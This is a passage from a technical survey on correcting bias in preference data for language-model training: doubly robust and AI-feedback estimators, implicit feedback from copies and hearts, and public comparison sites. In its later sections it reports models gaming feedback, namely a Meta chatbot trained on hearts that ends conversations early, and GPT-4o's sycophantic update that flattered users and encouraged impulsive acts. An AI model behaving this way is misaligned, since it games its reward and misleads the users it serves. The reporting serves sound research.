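Let $y_i^{(1)}$ and $y_i^{(2)}$ be the two responses to prompt $x_i$, and let $z_i$ be 1 if the first won and 0 otherwise. A preference model $\hat g(x, y, y')$ predicts the chance that $y$ beats $y'$. The *direct* estimator samples responses from the new policy and predicts how often they would beat the old ones:

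$$\hat p_{\text{direct}} = \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\hat g(x_i, y, y_i^{(1)}) + \hat g(x_i, y, y_i^{(2)})\big]$$

The *weighted* estimator uses only recorded choices, with $w_i^{(1)}$ and $w_i^{(2)}$ as the two responses' importance weights:

$$\hat p_{\text{weighted}} = \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big[w_i^{(1)} z_i + w_i^{(2)}(1 - z_i)\big]$$

The *combined* estimator adds the weighted prediction errors to the direct estimate:

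$$\hat p_{\text{combined}} = \hat p_{\text{direct}} + \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(w_i^{(1)} - w_i^{(2)}\big)\big(z_i - \hat g(x_i, y_i^{(1)}, y_i^{(2)})\big)$$

The difference between the weights appears because the method uses each pair in both orders, once with the first response standing in for the new policy's output and once with the second. Using both orders makes the estimate less noisy. A pair whose responses have equal weights adds nothing to the correction.

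Suppose people prefer a detailed answer to a plain one 70% of the time and have no preference between two answers of the same kind. The new model should then beat the old one 58% of the time. A preference model that predicts 50% for every pair gives a direct estimate of 50%. Only mixed pairs, with one detailed and one plain answer, contribute to the correction. They make up 18% of the old data. Their weights differ by about 4.4, and the preference model underestimates the detailed answer's chance of winning by 20 points, so the correction is ½ × 0.18 × 4.4 × 20, or 8 points.

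Each response's weight here is a single ratio, whereas retraining a reward model on the new policy's pairs requires a product of two ratios, which makes the estimates much less precise. In the earlier calculation with 100-token responses, the log weight of a pair had a standard deviation of about 3, which left an effective share of 0.012%. For a single response, the standard deviation is about 2.1 and the effective share is about 1.1%.

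The method needs only one ratio because the opponent is always the old model, so its target still depends on which model wrote the old responses. If preferences are cyclic, as in the earlier example with three styles, the policy with the highest win rate can change with the style the old model wrote most, even when the win rate is estimated perfectly.

Xu and colleagues prove that the combined estimator's mean squared error equals the lowest achievable for this problem, plus terms that vanish as data accumulates, plus a bias term on the order of

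$$\left\|\frac{\hat\mu}{\mu} - 1\right\|^2 \cdot \big\|\hat g - g\big\|^2$$

The double bars denote root-mean-square error. If both errors are about 0.1, the corresponding bias is on the order of 0.01. The paper proves a similar result for *doubly robust preference optimization* (DRPO), which trains a policy to maximize the combined estimate minus a KL penalty. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, the bound for DRPO contains the product of the reward error and the reference-model error. The PPO bound contains the whole reward error, and the DPO bound contains the whole reference-model error.

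These bounds omit the largest possible weight as a fixed constant, but for language it can be enormous. If every token can be up to 10% more likely under the new policy, the weight of a 128-token response can reach about 200,000.

### Tests of the estimator and the training method

To test the estimator where they knew the answer, Xu and colleagues used a 125-million-parameter model that completed film reviews, with a sentiment classifier in place of human judges. A version trained with DPO had a true win rate of 68.1% over the original. The researchers then estimated this figure from samples of pairs, running 500 simulations. In some runs they replaced the preference model with random numbers, and in others they calculated the weights from the wrong sampling policy.

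With both parts wrong, the error was large and barely improved beyond 800 pairs. With either part right, it was much smaller, and with both right it was close to zero at 1,500 pairs. They repeated the test with a 7-billion-parameter model. Converted to typical errors in percentage points, the results were:

| Preference model | Sampling policy | 500 pairs | 1,000 pairs | 3,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
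| Right | Right | 4.7 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| Random | Right | 15.8 | 13.7 | 12.9 |
| Right | Wrong | 25.9 | 14.6 | 9.2 |
| Random | Wrong | 51.5 | 26.3 | 21.4 |

In the second row, the error levels off at about 13 points, although in theory it should approach zero. This is probably because the researchers clipped the weights at 100, so the weights no longer matched the true ratios even though the sampling policy was correct. Clipping doesn't cause this problem when the predictions are correct, because their errors average zero whatever the weights, and the error in the third row keeps falling.

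They also trained policies with DRPO. On Reddit summaries, with a 1-billion-parameter model and an OpenAI model as the judge, DRPO clearly beat PPO and DPO. It also beat seven variants of DPO, with win rates from 57.5% against ORPO to 98.5% against IPO. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, the results depended on the preference model. A version of DRPO that used a Bradley–Terry reward model won 57% of comparisons with PPO but was about level with DPO. A version whose preference model didn't assume Bradley–Terry did best. On AlpacaEval 2.0, that version roughly matched three DPO variants designed for noisy labels and beat the other methods.

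The comparisons with DPO don't show how much the correction contributed, because DRPO also samples two or three fresh responses per prompt at every update and scores them with the preference model, which plain DPO does not do. Swamy and colleagues found that fresh responses alone improved DPO by 10 to 12 points on Reddit summaries. A direct test would train DRPO with and without the correction term and keep everything else the same.

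Xu and colleagues also restricted the correction heavily by keeping every weight between 0.04 and 2.5 during training. In the example with plain and detailed answers, this would halve the weight of a detailed answer and give an estimate of 65%, the same as when the developer misjudged the old model's share. If log weights are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2, about 70% of the new policy's responses have weights above 2.5. For these responses, DRPO relies more on the preference model than it would in theory.

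The method also assumes that both responses in a pair are independent samples from one policy. HelpSteer3-Preference always pairs responses from two different models, and in Community Alignment, one model writes several contrasting responses together. A developer with such data would have to derive new weights from the joint probability of the pair. If people vote more often when they prefer one kind of response, the recorded prediction errors are a biased sample, so neither the predictions nor the policy ratios correct the estimate.

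Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, removes a different assumption, the fixed curve that the Bradley–Terry model uses to turn a difference in reward into a chance of winning. Kallus's methods learn that curve from the data, but they still give each response a single score, so they can't represent cyclic preferences. Their coverage condition holds automatically when both responses are independent samples from the reference model, which is a good reason to collect data that way.

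### When each text has its own rating

Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency (2024), in *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem*, had already applied doubly robust estimation to language models, but for data in which each text has one numerical rating. They wanted a model whose texts would get the highest average rating if a random person read them. They left comparisons between pairs of texts to future work.

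Their first method, *causal preference optimization* (CPO), weights each rating by the text's probability under the new model divided by its probability in the experiment. The doubly robust version, DR-CPO, adds predicted ratings for texts from a fixed language model, again with importance weights. If researchers assign texts to readers at random, they know the assignment probabilities, so the estimate is provably unbiased even when the predictions are wrong.

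Random assignment prevents readers' tastes from influencing what they read, but it doesn't provide overlap. If each reader gets a random text from a list of 1,000, each listed text has a probability of 1/1,000 and every other text has a probability of zero. A language model will mostly write texts that aren't on the list. In their experiments, Lin and colleagues therefore estimated the probabilities with a Llama 2 7B model trained on the listed texts. This makes overlap more plausible, but it replaces known probabilities with estimates, which weakens the guarantee.

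The results were mixed. One dataset contained social media comments that people had marked as hateful or not. GPT-4 judged DR-CPO's text to be less hateful than text from a model trained on predicted ratings alone. DR-CPO also did better than CPO, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. The other dataset recorded how strongly people supported US help for Hong Kong after reading a short text. Estimated average support, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 26.0 for CPO, 25.2 for DR-CPO, 24.5 for a model with no preference training and 22.3 for training on predicted ratings alone. Readers' answers were hard to predict from the text, so the predictions probably added more noise than information.

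Lin and colleagues then trained the prediction model on Hong Kong ratings with their signs reversed, so that it favored the least persuasive texts. Training on predictions alone gave significantly worse results than before, while DR-CPO's results improved. Double robustness doesn't explain that improvement, so the test supports the theory less clearly than it first appears to.

### Correcting AI labels with human labels

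An AI judge can also supply predicted preferences. Liu and colleagues describe training on AI feedback as replacing the probability that people prefer a response with the probability that an AI judge prefers it. The judge can label every pair, so no labels are missing. The remaining error is the difference between the judge's preferences and people's.

A developer can measure that difference by having people label some of the same pairs. Suppose an AI judge compares 20,000 pairs and picks the longer response 70% of the time. In a random sample of 1,000 of these pairs, the judge picks the longer response 71% of the time, while people pick it 58% of the time. The judge therefore overstates the preference for length by 13 points, and subtracting those from 70% gives a corrected figure of 57%. This method is called *prediction-powered inference*, and it combines a small set of human labels with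 predictions for a larger set.

*DeDPO* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) applies the same correction to DPO for image generators. It calculates the DPO loss with AI labels on all pairs, then adds the average difference between the loss with human labels and the loss with AI labels on the pairs that people judged. For any fixed policy, this gives an unbiased estimate of the loss with human labels on every pair, however bad the AI labels are. The method needs no policy ratios because people label a random sample of the same pairs.

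Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, extend the idea to human labels collected on a different model's responses. With $N$ AI-labeled pairs and $n$ human-labeled ones, their *debiased DPO* (DDPO) minimizes

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \ell(\hat z_j) \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\big[\ell(z_i) - \ell(\hat z_i)\big]$$

where $\ell$ is the DPO loss on a pair, $z$ is the human label and $\hat z$ is the AI label. The weight $w_i$ is the probability of both responses under the model that wrote the AI-labeled pairs, divided by their probability under the model that wrote the human-labeled ones. It is therefore a product of two ratios again, with the same problems for long responses.

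When the person and the judge agree, the term in square brackets is zero. When they disagree, it simplifies to minus the lead the policy gives to the person's choice. That term doesn't limit the lead, so a flexible policy could lower the loss without limit by memorizing the disputed pairs. The proof that the loss is unbiased for a fixed policy doesn't rule this out. Developers should therefore watch performance on human-labeled pairs held out of training.

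Xia and colleagues tested DDPO on three tasks. To imitate AI labels, they randomly reversed 40% of the original labels, then restored the correct labels for 20% of the pairs. In a fourth test, a small Qwen3 model was the cheap judge and a larger one stood in for people. These are win rates at a low sampling temperature:

| Task | Source of "human" labels | DPO on mixed labels | DDPO | DPO on all "human" labels |
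|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | GPT-4o mini | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% |
| Summaries | People | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Dialogue | People | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Dialogue, with a weak judge | Qwen3-30B | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |

DDPO recovered most of the benefit of full labeling in every row, but the first three rows test random errors instead of a judge's systematic bias. If people prefer a response 70% of the time, reversing 40% of the labels at random lowers this to 54%, so the same response still wins. A judge biased toward padding could change which response wins, so the fourth row is more informative.

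The reported comparisons also omit DPO trained on the human labels alone, which simple arithmetic suggests could be a strong competitor. Correcting the AI labels removes the judge's bias, but every disagreement between the judge and people adds noise. When two models are about equally good, 1,000 human labels estimate the win rate with a standard error of 1.6 points. Adding corrected AI labels for another 20,000 pairs lowers this to 1.1 points if the judge disagrees with people 10% of the time, but raises it to 2.0 points if they disagree 38% of the time, as the two judges did in the fourth test.

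A refinement called PPI++ addresses this by adjusting how much the AI predictions contribute. Xia and colleagues tried something similar by giving human labels extra weight in their second method, *debiased identity preference optimization* (DIPO), which has the same structure as DRPO but uses an AI judge as its preference model. The extra weight improved DIPO in every test. For summaries with two AI judges that agreed 78% of the time, DIPO raised the win rate from 77.6% to 79.0%, and the extra weight raised it to 82.4%. At a higher sampling temperature, however, a simpler method trained on the uncorrected mixture reached 74.6%, while DIPO reached 67.8%, or 73.1% with the extra weight.

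The judge's average bias can also change as the policy changes. Suppose a judge overrates padded answers by 20 points and the old policy pads 1% of its answers. The average bias is 0.2 points, and 1,000 human labels on the old answers include only about ten padded ones. If the new policy pads half of its answers, the average bias grows to 10 points, and most of the correction depends on those ten labels.

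A developer can avoid this by having people judge a random sample of the current model's pairs that the AI judge labels, which makes all the weights 1. At Lambert's estimate, 1,000 such labels would cost $1,000 to $10,000. If the developer prefers to send difficult pairs to people, it needs to know each pair's chance of selection and should divide that pair's correction by that chance. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most work applying prediction-powered inference to AI evaluation assumes a selection rule that doesn't depend on earlier preferences, so a rule that does depend on them needs its own analysis.

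### How much carries over from recommender systems

For a recommender, the doubly robust estimate of average error over all $U$ users and $I$ items is

$$\hat R = \frac{1}{U \cdot I}\sum_{u,i}\left[\hat\delta_{u,i} + \frac{O_{u,i}\,(\delta_{u,i} - \hat\delta_{u,i})}{\hat P_{u,i}}\right]$$

where $\hat\delta_{u,i}$ is the predicted error, $\hat P_{u,i}$ is the estimated propensity, and the other symbols are the same as for inverse propensity weighting. The structure carries over to language models directly, and so does the product of errors in the bias. The ingredients are different:

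| | Recommender system | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| What the predictions cover | Every cell in a finite table | Fresh samples from the current policy |
| How the method weights errors | One divided by the propensity | Ratio of probabilities under two policies |
| What people judge | One item | Two responses, so each needs an opponent |
| What the estimate is for | Usually a fixed set of users and items | A policy that changes during training |

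A developer knows the sampling probabilities exactly if it sampled responses from its own model and required a judgment on every pair. This meets one of the two conditions in the double guarantee before anyone trains a preference model. For long responses, though, the exact weights may still be too uneven to use, and clipping them gives up the guarantee.

No version of the method can correct predictions about responses that the old model never wrote. Suppose a new model gives plain answers 40% of the time, detailed ones 40%, and quizzes 20%, and the old model never wrote quizzes. If the prediction model again assumes 60% approval for everything, the correction fixes the prediction for detailed answers and gives an overall estimate of 68%. The true figure could be anywhere from 56%, if everyone dislikes the quizzes, to 76%, if everyone likes them. Even with correct weights, the judged answers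 contain no information about where in that range it lies.

In *Generative Policy Improvement from Observational Data*, Schweisthal, Frauen and colleagues (2026) argue that overlap between individual texts is usually too weak for this kind of estimation. Their method, PolicyLift, sorts texts into a small number of learned categories and predicts which category will work best for each prompt. It then samples from the old model until it gets a response in that category. PolicyLift requires one numerical outcome for each text, so it would have to be adapted for pairwise preference data.

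In the running example, PolicyLift would choose detailed answers and need ten samples on average to get one. The expected approval is 80%, because people judged the same kind of detailed answers. A new model trained to write detailed answers might not reach 80%, since its answers could contain more padding.

Schweisthal and colleagues used predictions alone instead of doubly robust estimation, partly because PolicyLift learns categories that each span many kinds of prompt. On a movie-description benchmark with a simulated audience, PolicyLift raised the average outcome from 0.103 to 0.236. Switching to a doubly robust estimate cut the gain from 0.133 to 0.109 and made no clear difference on two other datasets. With a few well-covered categories, the extra correction may not reduce bias enough to justify the noise it adds.

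PolicyLift can't improve answers within a category or produce a kind of answer the old model never writes. To learn what people think of the quizzes, a developer has to show people some quizzes.

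## Learning from feedback that users choose to give

Users of a chat app choose whether to press a thumbs button, pick between two replies or copy an answer, and most of the time they do none of these. This makes voluntary feedback the closest match to LaunchCast's song ratings. Importance weights based on the model's response probabilities can't correct for which users give feedback.

### How often users respond, and who does

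Rates of feedback differ greatly between products. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) covers the public trial of BlenderBot 3, a research chatbot from Meta. In *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), Nam, Salawa and Chandra studied 372 Google developers who used the company's internal coding assistant. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Han, Chen and colleagues trained a model on the hearts that users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to a message.

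| Product | Feedback | How often users gave it |
|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot 3, August to November 2022 | Thumbs | 4.8% of the bot's messages, 19% of conversations |
| Google's coding assistant, March to May 2025 | Thumbs | 0.6% of turns, 2% of conversations |
| Meta AI | Hearts | About 0.1% of messages |

People who try a research demo may expect to give feedback, but a developer fixing a bug has little reason to. In the BlenderBot trial, 31% of users pressed a thumbs button at least once. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier estimate that only 1–3% of users give feedback.

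When very few users give feedback, a difference of less than half a percentage point between the feedback rates of satisfied and dissatisfied users can double the weight of complaints.

Some differences between users who give feedback and those who don't are easy to correct. *Constraining Participation* (2024) reports a survey of 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023. Daily users were more likely than others to have pressed a thumbs button, and people who had used other AI tools were more likely to have written comments. Both associations were weak, and the sample doesn't represent ChatGPT's users. A company that logs how often people use its app can give more weight to ratings from occasional users. Some users may also not give feedback for reasons unrelated to their opinions. Of 78 respondents who hadn't given feedback, about a third didn't know they could.

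The balance of praise and complaint also depends on the type of feedback. BlenderBot's users pressed thumbs up slightly more often than thumbs down. At Google, a language model classified the tone of developers' follow-up messages, labeling about 7% of turns negative and 1% positive. Nam and colleagues suggest that developers often have to correct the assistant to get a better answer, but don't need to praise it.

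Users give much more feedback in follow-up messages than through buttons. An automated search in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) found feedback in 454 of 1,000 multi-turn conversations from one public dataset and 485 of 1,000 from another. But this kind of feedback requires a second message. About a third of the conversations in Google's study contained only one message from the developer, and the logs don't show whether those developers were satisfied or gave up.

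The feedback users do give isn't always reliable. In *BlenderBot 3* (2022), paid workers reviewed replies that users had rated and agreed with 70% of the likes and 79% of the dislikes. Some of the disagreement may reflect different tastes rather than careless clicks.

### Liking a response and copying it

ImplicitRM, a method that Wang and colleagues proposed in their 2026 paper on implicit feedback, tries to separate users' opinions from their habits. *Implicit feedback* means actions such as copying or skipping that hint at a preference without stating one. Let $\ell$ be 1 if a user likes a response and 0 if not. Let $t$ be 1 if the user is inclined to act on a response they like, and let $c$ be 1 if the app records a copy. The method assumes that

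$$c = \ell \cdot t$$

A copy therefore shows that the user liked the response, but a user who doesn't copy a response may have disliked it, or may have liked it and had no use for a copy. Wang and colleagues give the example of users who copy good answers to factual questions but rarely copy anything from a casual chat, however much they enjoy it.

Let $q$ be the chance that a user likes a particular response and $h$ the chance that they are inclined to act. Copies then occur at a rate of $qh$. If 1,000 users see the response and 100 copy it, either of these situations could be the true one:

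| Group | Copy recorded | If 50% like it and 20% act | If 20% like it and 50% act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes it, inclined to act | Yes | 100 | 100 |
| Dislikes it, inclined to act | No | 100 | 400 |
| Likes it, not inclined to act | No | 400 | 100 |
| Dislikes it, not inclined to act | No | 400 | 400 |

ImplicitRM trains two small networks that take the same language model's representation of the prompt and response as input. One predicts $q$ and serves as the reward model. The other predicts $h$. For each batch of responses, training does the following:

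1. The networks predict $q$ and $h$ for every response.
2. The method assigns each copied response to the first group. It splits each uncopied response among the other three groups in proportion to their predicted probabilities.
3. It updates the first network using the share of each response that falls in the two "likes it" groups, and the second using the share in the two "inclined to act" groups.

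In step 2, the chance that a user liked a response they didn't copy is

$$P(\text{liked} \mid \text{not copied}) = \frac{q(1-h)}{1-qh}$$

With $q = 0.5$ and $h = 0.2$, this is 44%. The first network's training target is 1 for the 10% of views that led to a copy and 0.44 for the other 90%, so the average target is 0.5.

Wang and colleagues prove that if the group probabilities are right, the average training loss equals the loss the developer would get if they knew every user's true opinion. In the example, the targets average to the true liking rate if $q$ is 0.5 and $h$ is 0.2.

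### Why copies can't separate the two

The theorem assumes that the group probabilities are correct, but getting them right is the hardest part. The developer needs to know both $q$ and $h$, and can learn only their product from copies. If the networks predict $q = 0.2$ and $h = 0.5$, the chance that an uncopied response was liked is 11%, and the targets average to 20%. Those predictions fit the data just as well, so training won't change them.

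The updates can therefore stop at any pair of values whose product is 0.1. If both predictions start at 50% and the developer applies the updates in full, the first round moves both to 40%, and they eventually settle at about 32%. A different starting point would lead to different final values, and more data wouldn't show which pair is right.

The two networks have the same structure and receive the same input, so swapping them also leaves the probability of every copy unchanged. The loss therefore doesn't determine which network learns preferences and which learns habits.

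The proof also assumes that, for a given text, whether a user likes it is independent of whether the user is inclined to act. This assumption doesn't help with copies, because it holds in both columns of the table. It would help with thumbs ratings, which record both likes and dislikes, but only by ruling out the bias that a developer is worried about.

A developer needs another assumption or other data. One useful assumption is that the inclination to copy depends on the prompt and not on the response. A request for a recipe may lead to more copying than a request for comfort. Under this assumption, the response with the highest copy rate for a given prompt is also the one that the most people like. Reinforcement learning mainly needs to compare responses to the same prompt. The assumption fails if some responses are easier to copy than others, such as code in a separate box with its own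 copy button.

A developer can also assume that users copy the responses they like at the same rate $h$ for every response, and that nearly all users like the best responses. The highest copy rate is then approximately $h$. If it is 20%, a copy rate of 10% means that half of users like the response. Equivalently, the developer can count each copy five times, which is inverse propensity weighting with a known propensity.

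Experimenting with the button gives only part of the answer. Suppose the company makes the copy button more prominent for a random half of users, and their copy rate rises from 10% to 20%. If the button doesn't affect people's opinions, the share who like the response could still be anywhere from 20% to 100%. To separate $q$ from $h$ without such assumptions, the company again needs judgments from randomly chosen users.

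Chang and colleagues recorded the mouse movements of 59 paid workers reading chatbot replies and used webcams to estimate where they were looking. The workers had to rate the replies before they could ask another question, so the researchers had both behavior and preferences. Reward models that used only the text predicted the preferred reply about 55% of the time, while one that added mouse and gaze data reached 64%.

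Behavior can therefore add information that the text lacks, although 64% is far from reliable. The participants also knew that the website was recording them and had to spend at least 90 seconds on each conversation, so ordinary users may read differently.

### ImplicitRM in simulation

Wang and colleagues tested ImplicitRM on three datasets in which every response already had a score. The scores measure helpfulness in HelpSteer, overall quality in UltraFeedback and the severity of any harm in PKU-SafeRLHF. The researchers converted the scores into likes and dislikes, then simulated which likes a product would have recorded, rather than observing whether real users chose to copy a response.

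The table shows $R^2$ on test responses with complete labels. A score of 1 means the predictions are perfect, and 0 means they are no better than predicting the average for every response. The naive method treats every response without recorded feedback as a dislike.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0.118 | 0.146 | 0.554 |
| Inverse propensity | 0.055 | 0.148 | 0.591 |
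| Doubly robust | 0.103 | 0.231 | 0.501 |
| Best other method tested | 0.279 | 0.475 | 0.754 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.311 | 0.521 | 0.787 |

Inverse propensity weighting did worse than the naive method on HelpSteer, and the doubly robust method did worse on two of the three datasets. Both methods were developed for explicit ratings, where researchers can see which ratings are missing. To apply them to data on which responses users copied, the researchers treated each uncopied response as a dislike. Weighting changes how much these labels count, but it doesn't correct the label when a user liked a response without copying it.

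ImplicitRM had the highest $R^2$ on all three datasets, but the simulation left out the difficulty ImplicitRM was designed for. According to the paper's appendix, the chance that a user would act was 1 for a liked response and 0.5 for a disliked one. The researchers then hid or restored feedback at random so that a chosen share of likes was on record. A liked recipe was therefore as likely to leave a record as a liked joke. The lower chance for disliked responses made no difference, because a disliked response never produces a copy.

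These conditions roughly match the assumption of a constant acting rate, which makes the problem easier. Even so, the likelihood alone is not enough to identify the right solution. The form of the networks, their starting values and when training stopped must also have affected the result, and the same choices could lead to a wrong solution on real data.

In another test, the researchers stopped updating the network that predicts $h$, and $R^2$ on PKU-SafeRLHF fell from 0.787 to 0.646. They conclude that the chance of acting varies between responses. But freezing this network also prevents it from learning the right overall rate, which would lower $R^2$ even if the chance never varied.

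Real feedback is also much scarcer than in the paper's experiments. The lowest setting recorded feedback for 10% of liked responses, while Meta AI's users put hearts on about 0.1% of all messages. The gap between ImplicitRM and the naive method was largest at the 10% setting, but the paper doesn't test whether ImplicitRM still works with a hundredth as much feedback.

Wang and colleagues then used reward models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF to train chat models. With Qwen2.5-7B, the safety score on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, was 0.838 with the naive reward model, 0.906 with the best competing method and 0.926 with ImplicitRM. The experiment treated a response as "liked" if its labeled harm was low. Real users who ask for something harmful may well copy the harmful answer and ignore the refusal, so a model trained on what they copy could learn to give harmful answers.

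### Weights for who responds, and careless votes

ImplicitRM assumes that copying a response always signals approval. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this as a limitation, because people misclick. *CausalRM* (March 2026), by Wang, Pan and colleagues, several of whom also worked on ImplicitRM, learns from clicks, copies and upvotes. It adjusts the loss for errors in this feedback and, to account for users choosing whether to give it, reweights examples by the probability that a user gives feedback on a given response. The paper reports gains of 49.2% on the safety benchmark WildGuardMix and 32.7% on HarmBench.

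How much such weights can correct depends on what the probability of voting is based on. In the earlier example, 10,000 users saw the same two replies, and those who preferred the detailed one were three times as likely to vote. A probability based only on the text would be the same for all 360 votes, so weighting would leave the result unchanged. To correct the result, the developer would need to know how a user's chance of voting depends on which reply the user prefers.

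*Users as Annotators* proposes a model of carelessness for products that sometimes ask users to choose between two replies. The replies come from two different language models, A and B, and attentive users would prefer A's reply with probability $\mu$. Each user has an attentiveness $\eta$ between 0, for someone who clicks at random, and 1. The chance that a user picks A is

$$P(\text{A}) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \eta\left(\mu - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

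An algorithm alternates between estimating how attentive each user is and estimating how attentiveness varies across users. The developer then trains only on votes from attentive users.

This model has the same difficulty as ImplicitRM. If a user picks A 60% of the time, A may be slightly better and the user fully attentive ($\mu = 0.6$, $\eta = 1$), or A may always be better and the user mostly careless ($\mu = 1$, $\eta = 0.2$). The paper therefore gets $\mu$ from experts, who label a few tens of comparisons, instead of from the users' votes. With enough users and votes, the algorithm then provably finds the right distribution of attentiveness if $\mu$ is the same for everyone.

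A few dozen labels may not be enough when the models are close in quality. With 50 labels and a true $\mu$ of 0.6, the 95% range runs from about 46% to 74%, so the experts' labels could favor the worse model. Choosing two models that differ more in quality would help.

The developer also needs many votes from each person. When $\mu$ is 0.6, a perfectly attentive user picks A 60% of the time and a random clicker picks it 50% of the time. Even with 100 votes from a user, the developer can estimate that user's rate only to within about 10 points. Google's 372 developers gave about 200 thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings in nine weeks, or roughly one for every two people. Asking users to compare two replies may get more responses, but probably not 100 from a typical user.

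The filter can also discard votes from careful users with unusual taste. Suppose A is better by most people's standards but writes longer answers, and one user carefully picks B's shorter ones 70% of the time. If the developer assumes that $\mu$ is 0.6 for everyone, the model will classify this user as inattentive and discard the votes. The paper suggests grouping users or taking their prompts into account when $\mu$ varies. Neither step gives the developer any information about people who close the comparison without voting.

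### Training on hearts at Meta

Han and colleagues tested this kind of training in a live product. They considered hearts, thumbs up and thumbs down, and chose hearts partly because they were linked to continued use. A 10-point rise in the share of first-day messages with a heart was associated with 8% higher odds that a new user was still active in the second week. This is a correlation, and people who already like a product may give more hearts.

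Han and colleagues trained a reward model, P[Love], on a million examples from Meta AI, with each message labeled 1 if it had a heart and 0 if it didn't. P[Love] therefore predicts the chance of a heart reaction, without separating whether users like a message from whether they choose to react to it. The researchers describe hearts as a practical substitute for satisfaction and don't claim to measure satisfaction itself.

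P[Love] was good at this narrower task. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score correlated at 0.95 with changes in how often real users gave hearts. But it was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals because users rarely gave refusals a heart. Filtering the training data barely helped with refusals, so the researchers relied on a separate safety reward.

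They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with different weights on P[Love], alongside fixed weights for helpfulness and safety. Randomly assigned users tried each version, with at least a million prompts per version:

| Weight on P[Love] | Change in rate of hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
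| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often gave a heart at the end of a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The model trained with the highest weight on hearts learned to end conversations too early and sometimes said goodbye turn after turn. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

The goodbyes probably explain little of the 28% increase. If "bye" still doubled the chance of a heart, raising its share of responses by two percentage points would increase hearts by only about 2%. The researchers mostly noticed a warmer, more cheerful tone, and hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

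Random assignment shows that the training caused the increase, but not whether users were more satisfied. The 28% increase could have occurred because more people liked the replies, or because the same number liked them and a cheerful tone prompted more of them to react. Also asking a random sample of users for their opinions could have distinguished the two explanations.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

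OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on April 24 and 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it on April 28 because the model had become *sycophantic*, meaning it tried too hard to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI believes these changes together "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been limiting sycophancy. It says user feedback can favor agreeable responses and probably made the sycophancy worse, but it doesn't name the ratings as the only cause.

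Before OpenAI released the update, its automated tests generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but trials with a small number of users favored the new version, and OpenAI released it. Those trials measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two replies and usage patterns, so they relied partly on the same kind of feedback as the training.

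OpenAI doesn't report how many users pressed the buttons, who they were or how much weight their ratings received. It doesn't attribute the problem to selection bias, though selection could have contributed. If 60% of users like a frank reply and 60% like a flattering one, but people who enjoy flattery are twice as likely to press thumbs up, the flattering reply gets twice as many thumbs up. Correcting for who responds would show that the two replies are equally popular.

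Flattering replies could also get higher ratings than frank ones if every user rated every reply. For example, 75% of users might like the flattering reply when they read it and 60% might like the frank one, even though a month later more of them are glad of the frank advice. No ratings are missing in that case, so correcting for selection would change nothing. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement about the same update, supports this second explanation. It says the company focused too much on short-term feedback and will give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

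Users who later regret following a chatbot's advice may also never return to say so, as *Who's in Charge?* (2026) notes. The paper analyzes 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from December 2025. In about 0.05% of them, users appeared to have adopted false beliefs or acted on them after the chatbot's encouragement. Most of these users still held the beliefs when the conversation ended, and some thanked the chatbot.

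A company could distinguish the two explanations by asking randomly chosen users to rate a reply immediately and again several weeks later. If voluntary ratings favor flattery but the immediate ratings from these users don't, selection is part of the problem. If the immediate ratings also favor flattery but the later ones don't, the company should train on the later ones.

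## Using prompts and votes from public model-comparison sites

A company with few users of its own can use prompts and votes from a public website. The best known is Chatbot Arena, which opened in April 2023, later became LMArena and is now called Arena. A visitor writes a prompt and reads answers from two models whose names the site hides. The visitor can vote for either answer, a tie or "both are bad", and the site reveals the names afterward. The votes feed a public leaderboard, and Arena shares part of its data with researchers and model developers.

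Arena's software picks the two models, so Arena can know how likely each pairing was. But visitors decide whether to come, what to ask and whether to vote.

### Who votes, and on what

Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, counted about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users by January 2024. They expected most users to be hobbyists and researchers who enjoy trying new models. Readers can't confirm this from the public log, which identifies voters only by a code derived from their network address. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, found that the most active 1% of these codes accounted for 22% of the votes they studied.

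Researchers have more control with a recruited panel, such as PRISM's, because they can decide whom to invite, ask participants about themselves and require them to judge every comparison. But panels are usually much smaller (Community Alignment had 3,603 annotators), and paid participants may ask different questions from people who need an answer.

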